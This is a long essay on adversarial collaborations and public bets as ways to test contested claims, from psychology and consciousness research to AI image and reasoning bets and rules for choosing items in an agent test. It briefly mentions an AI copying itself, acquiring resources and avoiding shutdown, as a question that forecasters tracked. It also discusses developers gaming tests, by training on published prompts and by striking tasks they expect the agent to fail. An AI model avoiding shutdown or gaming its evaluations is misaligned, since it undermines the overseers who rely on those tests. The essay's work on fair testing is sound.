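|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint design, with one unrelated question | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
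| 2. Hertwig's proposal, with no unrelated questions | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Kahneman's proposal, with five unrelated questions and a ranking | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment, although a second story, about a man called James, produced no conjunction effect with any wording. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated question, which asked how many of the 100 were high school teachers. The effect disappeared with the wording "and are", as he had predicted. Kahneman then proposed adding more unrelated questions and asking people to rank the groups first, and the effect came back.

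Each man won the experiment he had proposed because he knew the subject well enough to pick conditions in which he would be right. Neither had cheated, since both had seen the designs and the arbiter had the data. If only one of them had chosen the follow-up, readers would have seen only the half of the answer that supported him. An AI skeptic and a developer who each pick test items should expect a similar split in the results.

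Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected the idea that an ambiguous "and" caused the conjunction effect, and that the second had completely surprised him. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one factor but thought it too early to rule it out. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study and found no support for the ambiguity explanation (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). FORRT's replication database still lists the outcome as mixed, because the effect appeared for Linda but not for James (*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*).

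### Whether it matters who runs the session

Opponents who agree on the design may still get different results when they run it. In earlier tests, the psychologist Richard Wiseman, a skeptic about psychic powers, had found that people can't detect an unseen stare, while Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent, had found that they can. Wiseman and Schlitz report in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* that they still got different results when they used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure.

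Each experimenter tested 16 people. A volunteer sat alone with electrodes on two fingers to measure the skin's electrical resistance. About 20 metres away, the experimenter either stared at the volunteer on a television screen or looked away, in a random order, for 30 seconds at a time. At the end of each day, both experimenters copied all the data, including each other's, onto their own disks.

Schlitz's volunteers reacted differently when stared at, with a p-value of 0.04, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4% of the time. Wiseman's volunteers showed no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.64. One result can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other, so these p-values alone don't show that the result depended on the experimenter. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared the two groups directly,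 the p-value was 0.17, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

The second study, at Schlitz's laboratory, found the same split, according to the Psi Encyclopedia entry *Richard Wiseman*, on a psychical research society's website. The third study did not. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) suggested that either the psychic effect was real and something about the third study disrupted it, or the earlier results came from chance or unnoticed flaws. The second explanation is much more plausible, but the joint design did not oblige Schlitz to accept it.

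Suppose a developer and a skeptic each run an agent on 20 similar tasks, and it completes 14 for the developer and 10 for the skeptic. If the agent's true success rate is 60% for both of them, a gap of four or more will still occur about a quarter of the time. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on how large a gap would show that the operator mattered. Otherwise, they could mistake noise for favouritism or sabotage and accuse each other of it.

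### Agreed criteria without an agreed conclusion

The Cogitate consortium, an international group of neuroscientists, tried to leave less room for interpretation by having leading proponents of two theories of consciousness agree in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure for each. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts the information widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together, and its proponents locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

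The experiments showed images for varying lengths of time. The workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The other camp predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the image was visible. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and Dehaene and Tononi both signed it.

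In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity of 256 participants with scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull. Some of each theory's predictions held, but the second prefrontal burst and the sustained synchrony were generally missing.

A camp that doesn't find the signal it predicted can blame the instruments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how scientists measure consciousness, explains why the workspace theorists couldn't do that here. The same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the images appeared, and other parts of the brain had responded when the images vanished. AI tests need a similar control. If a developer blames the scaffold for an agent's failure on a task, it helps to have an easier task of the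 same kind that the agent completed with the same scaffold.

Even so, the consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists may reasonably keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction and revise the assumptions around it. Proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. That year, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Most of them had never signed the protocol, so they had made no promises about how they would respond to the results.

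The clearest concession came from a bet. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how Koch conceded, with the Cogitate results as support. Koch could lose because the bet had a deadline, which the theories did not.

Both camps are still willing to test their theories against each other. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to repeat the contest in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

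Narrow claims about AI models should be easier to settle. If a developer claims that an agent will complete at least 80 of a given 100 tasks and it completes only 65, the claim contains no broader theory that the developer could continue to defend. Disputes about bigger questions, such as whether language models can reason, are harder to settle because a skeptic could accept every score and still say that the tasks didn't require reasoning.

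### Hardly anyone changes sides

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had tried the method how it went. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and got answers from 29, who came from 13 of the projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they hadn't. The researchers classed the other 41% of answers as complicated, including one from a scholar who said that scientists' beliefs were irrelevant to science.

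None of the 29 said that the results favoured the opponent, so if any project had a clear loser, that person either didn't see the result that way or didn't answer the survey. Five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Some results really were mixed, and an arbiter of several projects said the projects tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

The participants liked the method anyway. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, although nine of those would want particular circumstances, such as the right opponent. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. It also took more effort, mainly because they had to argue about methods beforehand instead of after publication, but open conflict was rare.

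These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who answered came from a project that was finished or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down and ended in separate papers, but no one who had abandoned a project replied. A developer and a skeptic therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely their own collaboration is to break down.

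*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), from Replication Index, a blog critical of psychological research, is much harsher. It describes such projects as rare and often indecisive, with the parties agreeing only that more research is needed, and says there is no sign that they overcome human biases. That complaint is fair if the purpose is to make one side give in. According to the survey, though, the projects are also useful because opponents force each other to justify choices that would otherwise go unexamined. Several participants became more suspicious of experiments in general.

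Opponents in a dispute about AI have been just as hard to persuade. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse almost as bad, and 11 who doubted it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Moderators led about 35 one-hour calls in which opponents had to summarise each other's views.

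The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by about five percentage points, but the skeptics' arguments explain little of the change. Of the six members of the worried group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

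The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect that learning the answer in 2030 will narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

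One of their examples shows why even a very informative question closes so little of the gap. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Even after more than tripling, the estimate is still over 20 points below that of someone who says 25%.

The skeptics weren't much impressed by theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Progress in many other abilities would do little to resolve the disagreement, so a collaboration on testing an agent's bookkeeping could settle whether to buy the agent but would hardly affect the argument about whether AI is dangerous.

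### A verdict for people outside the dispute

If opponents can usually agree on a method but rarely change each other's minds, a test chosen by skeptics should be designed for people who haven't taken a side, such as a customer choosing an agent or a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. They need a scoring rule that both sides accepted before either knew whom it would favor, but they don't need the loser to concede.

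In the earlier example of 20 items from a skilled skeptic, the good model fails on 2% of such items and the bad one on 20%. The parties have to agree on how many failures among the 20 are enough to reject the claim.

| Failures needed to reject the claim | Chance that the good model is rejected | Chance that the bad model is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 33% | 1% |
| Two or more | 6% | 7% |
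| Three or more | 0.7% | 21% |

The skeptic wants one failure to be enough to reject the model, and the developer wants to require three. Requiring two gives each side about the same risk of losing when it is right, so an arbiter could easily defend that rule to both. But if the claim is that a safeguard stops people from getting help with a weapon, a regulator might prefer to reject after one failure, because accepting a bad model is then much worse than rejecting a good one. The parties have to choose the rule before the test, because a developer whose model has just failed once will find reasons to require three failures.

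Besides casting votes, the arbiters in Isch and colleagues' survey paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads and chased people who missed deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. An arbiter in an AI test could similarly grade answers without knowing which side chose the question, or whether a model or a human expert wrote the answer.

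Finding someone neutral may be the hardest part, since many people who know enough to judge an AI dispute work for a developer, take funding from an interested party or have already taken a public position. Replication Index expresses hope that AI will be able to declare winners in scientific debates, and Mellers, Yuan and their co-authors suggest that an AI tool can make a collaboration seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That may work for an argument about how people judge faces, but when the argument is about a language model, a skeptic has good reason to reject an AI referee from the same developer, because the two models may share the blind spots that Murty and colleagues warned about.

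A developer may also refuse to take part, particularly if it suspects it would lose. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents stay away. If a model is already on sale, a satisfied customer could act as the proponent and would need only an ordinary account. A safety claim about an unreleased model is harder to test this way, since nobody outside the company can run it.

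Participants will have to work faster than scientists usually do. Mellers and colleagues advise setting deadlines because delay leads to conflict. Speed also matters because AI developers replace their models so often. Cogitate published its results 26 months after its protocol, and models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in just over half that time.

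## Task lists and bets written by doubters

A public bet about AI is a form of adversarial collaboration that takes less coordination. Two people agree on a claim, some tasks, a pass mark and a deadline, and usually name a judge. The loser pays. Bets also leave a good record, because the terms are public and losers tend to explain what went wrong.

### Five pictures by June 2025

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, could draw almost any object but often combined objects wrongly. A request for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, produced the requested shapes and colours in the wrong places. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole as instructed. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor thought they were much more fundamental, because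 following the instructions required an internal model of the world, and offered to bet.

Vitor invited suggestions for the terms, so Alexander wrote them. The optimist therefore chose the items, and the skeptic only had to accept them as a fair test of the objection. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), sets out the five scenes:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth (stained glass)
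- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting)
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail (digital art)
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick (3D render)
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball (pixel art)

On June 1, 2025, Alexander would pick the best image model, and it would get ten tries at each of five scenes. He would win $100 if, for three of the scenes, at least one picture was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Some models refused to draw people, so robots could stand in for them.

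The test is easy to pass because the model gets ten tries at each scene. A model that draws a scene correctly only one time in 15 has an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries, since (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. If that is true of all five scenes, the model also has an even chance of winning the bet. These terms seem fair to Vitor, who had doubted that such systems could do this at all, but a win would be little evidence of how reliably they can do it.

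Alexander, who had $100 at stake, declared victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had agreed to run the prompts on its model Imagen, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, although only a hat suggested that the robot in the basketball picture was a farmer. Readers objected so strongly that Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on the llama, whose "bell" looked to some like a globe on its rump, and none of them saw a farmer. This left one pass instead of three, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

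Surge AI also showed people the pictures alone and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This is a good way to grade, because someone who knows what should be in a picture tends to find it there. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, used the method again on two borderline pictures of the astronaut and the fox. One person thought a cherry was popping out of the fox's mouth, and another saw a tongue.

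| Date | Model | Grader | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

The January 2024 verdict also annoyed people. Users of a prediction market had given a 62% chance that Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, would declare the bet won by the end of 2023, and one of them called him an asshole. By December 2024 a newer Imagen had probably met the bet's terms, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he left the bet open.

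In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after accepting that a basketball in a yellowish picture was red. The choice of judge had mattered a great deal when the models were near the pass mark, but it hardly mattered once a model was far above it. Ambiguous wording had also caused some of the earlier trouble. "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" doesn't specify who wears the hat, and some raters noticed. Vitor and Alexander could have found the ambiguity in an afternoon by showing the prompts to a few friends.

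### Marcus's objection to fixed prompts

Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but thought the bet was stupid. Alexander had introduced it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that five successes were not enough to establish such a general claim. The prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them, or hired people to produce many similar pictures, without giving the model any broader skill.

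Marcus then looked for new failures and found half a dozen in less than an hour. In one test, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. The first picture had a man with both arms, a bear with two heads, and a bicycle with one wheel.

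Training on the published prompts probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's success, since Marcus reports that it also got a different scene right, with a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee that had a red basketball on top. He called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he is right that the bet couldn't justify the word "master". The five scenes weren't a random sample, so their pass rate doesn't generalize to other scenes, and the rules allowed nine failures in ten attempts.

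The stage prompt is harder than it looks, though. A model that draws each of the five characters correctly 80% of the time would get the whole picture right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and would fail four attempts in a row about 20% of the time. A long prompt with all-or-nothing grading can therefore make a fairly competent model look incapable. Alexander found the same weakness when he asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared it to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

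### Did the goalposts move?

Alexander had already responded to Marcus's new examples of model failures in *My Bet* (2022), before Marcus found them. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, someone (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks, the next model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. To illustrate this, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right. It also got about four and a half right out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He tried a similar new question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and saw no sign that OpenAI had just patched the old ones.

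In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus denied that he had moved the goalposts. He argued that his criticism was about general weaknesses in areas such as physical and social reasoning, which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had set out in a 2019 book. The individual questions were only examples, so a model that answered the old ones but failed new ones of the same kind still had the weakness.

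Davis found a flaw in Alexander's comparison. Alexander retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the newer model had become worse at others. The method can also show progress where there is none. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, will get about half of its old failures right when asked again.

Marcus's method has the opposite flaw, since someone who publishes only new failures can't show whether they are becoming rarer without also recording how long each took to find. Marcus predicted in 2022 that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs where one had been enough before, and in 2025 he wrote that counterexamples would be much harder to find once AGI arrived. Both men therefore accepted, more or less, that search effort was worth measuring. Marcus and Davis published all their early trials, about 150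 on GPT-3 and 14 on DALL-E 2. The 2025 article reports the time spent but doesn't list every attempt.

The best evidence of progress comes from the skeptics. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) retested 17 old prompts, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. He gave the model three tries at each and described its mistakes between tries. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the prompts in November 2024. In July 2025, GPT-4o failed only four of those 11, although it also failed a new one, a bicycle with both pedals visible. It could remove the wheels from a bicycle but never got the chain right. Davis reran the successes as well as the failures, so he could also have detected a decline in performance.

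Image models have improved again since then, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of Marcus's stage prompt on the latest ones, such as the model in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. His complaint about spelling is mostly out of date. In June 2025, Marcus's *Image generation* showed a bicycle diagram that Google's Imagen 4 had labelled with nonsense words. By late 2026, eight of the nine models in Meow Apps' *AI image model comparison*, an ongoing test by a software vendor, could print an entire recipe correctly.

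Image generators have had more trouble leaving out body parts. Will Keleher, a blogger, asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. In *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test*, he reports that Google's model drew all eight legs and added a note acknowledging this. According to his *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closer but removed the wrong leg, and when asked to correct the picture, it drew a spider with five legs. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) suggest that models may fail at this because their training data rarely describe what is absent from a picture. They argue that larger models of the same kind won't solve the problem.

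Alexander had expected long prompts to become manageable once a model could plan a picture before drawing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI released such a model in 2026. This probably does not settle the matter. Li et al. (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, tested 38 image models on 1,080 prompts, each with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and found that composition was still limited in complicated scenes. A checklist would also grade Marcus's stage more fairly, since a model that draws four of the five characters correctly gets credit for four.

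Marcus and Alexander never bet against each other. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he also expected them to. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and would perhaps do better than a ten-year-old. Marcus offered a second bet in 2025 and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

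That prediction has a deadline but no definition of "easy". The two could turn it into a bet by agreeing that Marcus has one hour to try prompts of up to 50 words each, logs every attempt, and wins if he finds six failures that a teenager would notice. The prompts would be new, which meets his objection, and the number of attempts would show whether failures had become harder to find.

### Ten tasks from a skeptic's essays

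Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out the terms. Marcus, the skeptic, supplied the ten tasks, which came from two of his earlier essays. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and hardware progress is hard to predict.

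If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. Normally, only someone at least 91% sure of winning should take Brundage's side of the bet. The odds are weaker evidence of his confidence here, because each man promised to donate his own amount whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity. Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

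The bet's cost cap deals with elicitation better than most AI evaluations do. A task counts if AI could do it for a modest sum, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has tried. Brundage therefore can't lose just because a task has no commercial value. But the judges, a panel that both bettors have to approve, may have to decide what a system would have done in an experiment nobody ran. They can consult anyone, take months, and consider how general the successful systems are.

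The judges have yet to rule, so the middle column below is only an estimate for December 2026.

| Task | Likely state | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Close | How to test whether AI "knows when to laugh" |
| Follow a new novel | Probably done | How often "reliably" is |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Probably close | How many must be free of obvious hallucinations |
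| Master the basics of a new video game | Done for some simple games | Which games "almost any" covers |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Probably close | Who has to be persuaded |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Doubtful | What counts as a bug |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown | Whose taste decides |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Whose taste decides |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Done, if mathematics counts | Whether it does |
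| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Probably within reach | Who picks the papers |

The entry on video games is based largely on Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are much simpler than most commercial ones. For long creative work, the closest evidence is *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 check of earlier predictions. One prediction was that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of the author's favourites. The two AI models consulted agreed that this had clearly not happened yet. Writing a prize-worthy novel is a different task, but probably no easier.

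The pass mark gives these prize-level tasks a lot of weight. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so if it falls short on both the books and the screenplays, it has to do all eight of the others, including the bug-free code and a Nobel-caliber discovery.

The AI proofs of autumn 2026 show how much a judge's verdict can depend on a few words in a task. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. That sounds paradigm-shifting, but the task calls for "scientific discoveries" of Nobel caliber, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. One judge could read "Nobel-caliber" as a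 measure of importance and pass the proof, while another could insist on a discovery about the natural world.

The requirement of "little or no human involvement" is clearer. On December 2, Anthropic posted an AI solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, so this solution seems to qualify. The same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital's report (December 2026) says the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents, which makes it less clear that this proof qualifies.

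The task of converting proofs became much clearer after the bet began. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature, so a single obscure paper that AI couldn't convert might have decided the outcome. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage added a clarification that requires AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced back to them by reading a limited number of extra pages, a number the clarification leaves "TBA".

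Requiring 20 out of 20 is still severe, since a system that converts 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. It would need a rate of about 97% for an even chance. The choice of papers also matters, because 20 that Davis thinks are difficult would be a much harder test than 20 picked at random. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a version for the proof checker Lean, and the Anthropic proof also has a formal version that passed computer checks. These are good reasons to expect success, although checking a proof that an AI system wrote itself isn't quite the same as converting someone else's. Anyone could now run the test once the two sides have picked the 20 papers. The tasks about films and novels would benefit from a similar clarification, specifying the number of works, the questions and the pass mark.

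### Skeptics who hadn't looked at the items

Choosing the items doesn't help a skeptic who misjudges how hard they are. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu challenged a post on the forum LessWrong that gave at least a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, with odds of three to one in their favour. One person took each bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the first deadline.

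Four of the milestones were test results: 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams; 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems; 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, a robot that washes and puts away dishes, and a Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

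Barnett later explained why all of these except the dishwashing robot were poor choices. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and when he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems only required plugging numbers into a method. The best score had been just 6.9%, but that reflected weak elicitation more than hard problems, since it came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and spending on training was already growing fast enough to reach the billion-dollar milestone.

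The pass mark also hurt Barnett and Besiroglu, who would lose if any two of the seven events happened. If the events were independent and equally likely, a 23% chance of each would have given them about a 50% chance of losing. Brundage has the opposite problem because he needs eight out of ten, so he could easily lose even if each one is likely.

The odds also did not match the disagreement. One commenter pointed out that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance could sensibly refuse an even bet on a related question, so a lack of takers would have shown little. Winnings are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in another bet by having Caplan, the doubter, pay upfront and collect later if the world survives.

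Losing the bet changed Barnett's mind, but less than his opponents might have hoped. He brought forward his estimate of when AI would do very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his estimate of when it would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had always thought there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a changed economy, but AI could meet nearly all of his milestones without changing the economy. A milestone about the economy would have tested his doubts more directly, though it would have been harder to score.

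When a model did unexpectedly well on MATH, a forum user offered Barnett a second bet in which he could replace MATH with a better item. He declined because he didn't know of another good dataset and didn't want to spend time looking for one. Another user suggested dropping MATH and changing the odds on the other six items. Both ideas are sensible, but by then Barnett had little reason to accept either. The two sides should agree on how to replace items before the bet starts, when neither knows which item will turn out to be too easy. For instance, the skeptic could put two spare items in a sealed envelope, with a rule that one of them replaces any item that an existing model passes within the first month.

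## Ways to divide the choice of items between the two sides

In most of those bets, one side supplied the whole list of tasks and the other could only accept or refuse it. A developer and a skeptic can also share the choice. In the bookkeeping example, the developer claims that the agent completes 90% of a defined set of tasks, and the skeptic expects closer to 60%. They could choose the test tasks in at least five ways.

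| Arrangement | Order of moves | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic picks everything | Both define the domain, then the skeptic picks tasks from it | "Never" claims and safeguards |
| Half each | Both pick at the same time, in sealed lists | Disputes where neither side will accept the other's list |
| Propose and strike | One side lists tasks, then the other removes some | Lists with a few odd or extreme tasks |
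| Random sample plus skeptic's sample | Both agree on a full list, a draw picks some tasks, and the skeptic picks others | Claims about how often an agent succeeds |
| Adaptive picking | The skeptic sees each result before picking the next task | Finding where a weakness starts and ends |

### All of the tasks, or half of them

If the skeptic picks every item, the developer's main protection is the definition of the domain. Suppose the two sides define the domain as "monthly accounts for firms with fewer than 50 employees". The skeptic can then pick 30 firms that trade in four currencies and lose their receipts. The agent might fail most of these tasks and still be able to complete 90% of the work that small firms have.

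The developer can cheat at the earlier stage by asking for exclusions until only easy work is left. The best defence is to require the developer to exclude from its claim whatever it excludes from the test. For example, "completes 90% of bookkeeping tasks" might become the much less impressive "completes 90% of bookkeeping tasks with one currency and no missing receipts".

A test in which each side picks half the items mostly measures how well each side can pick, even though it looks fairer. The developer has probably run the agent thousands of times and can fill its half with tasks that the agent always completes. If the test has 60 tasks and a pass mark of 80%, an agent that completes all 30 of the developer's tasks needs only 18 of the skeptic's 30 to pass.

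Scoring the developer's half of the tasks separately from the skeptic's makes the results more useful. An agent is expected to complete the tasks its developer picked and fail the ones a skeptic picked, so people learn little from those results. But if it fails several of the developer's tasks, the developer doesn't understand its product, and if it completes nearly all of the skeptic's, the skeptic has probably underestimated it.

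### Why equal strikes favour the developer

American lawyers can strike a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In labour disputes, the two sides often take turns striking names from a list of seven arbitrators until one is left. Strikes work well for this purpose because each side mainly wants to avoid someone biased against it, and nobody is trying to measure the average arbitrator.

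A test of an agent is meant to measure an average, and strikes distort it. Suppose the agent would complete 80 of 100 random tasks, so the claim of 90% is false. Each side gets ten strikes and can predict every result. The developer removes ten of the 20 failures and the skeptic removes ten of the 80 successes, which leaves 70 successes out of 80 tasks, or 87.5%. The skeptic would need 40 strikes to bring the score down to 80%. Equal strikes favour the developer because failures are rarer than successes, so removing a failure changes the score more.

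Real predictions are less accurate, but the developer's will usually be better than the skeptic's because the developer can run the agent. If the skeptic proposes 30 tasks and the agent would fail nine of them, a developer that has secretly tried them all needs only nine strikes to get a perfect score. The developer should therefore have to make its strikes before it can run the agent on any of the tasks. The arbiter could also run the struck tasks and publish those results separately. If the agent fails far more of them than of the others, readers can guess that the developer struck tasks it expected the agent to fail. Objections that a task has no right answer should be handled separately from strikes, and the developer should have to give reasons for them.

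### Picking the next task after seeing the last result

Adaptive picking gets more information from a small number of tests. Suppose the agent can handle short ledgers but not long ones, and the skeptic wants to know where between 1 and 1,000 entries it starts to fail. The skeptic can find the exact length in ten tests by halving the range after each result, provided that the agent always succeeds below that length and always fails above it. Ten lengths fixed in advance would only narrow it to a range of about 90 entries.

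A skeptic who can choose when to stop may stop when the agent's score happens to be low. Suppose the skeptic wins if the score is below 80%, and the agent completes 90% of the kind of task the skeptic is picking. With exactly 30 tasks, the skeptic wins about 3% of the time. If the skeptic can stop after any task, including the first, they can win 44% of the time by waiting for the running score to fall below 80%. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the number of picks, though not on the picks themselves. They should also fix the version of the agent so that the developer can't repair it between results.

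Minnesota's recount law allows a safer form of early stopping. A losing candidate who pays for certain recounts may list up to three precincts (small voting districts) for officials to recount first, and may then waive the rest of the recount (Minnesota Statutes, 2025). A candidate who stops there has usually given up, so the option saves money without making it easier to win. A skeptic could have the same right to stop early if stopping meant accepting the claim.

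Even with a fixed number of picks, the final score can't be used to estimate the agent's overall success rate. A skeptic who finds one failure will try more tasks like it, so the score falls as the skeptic learns, whatever the overall rate is.

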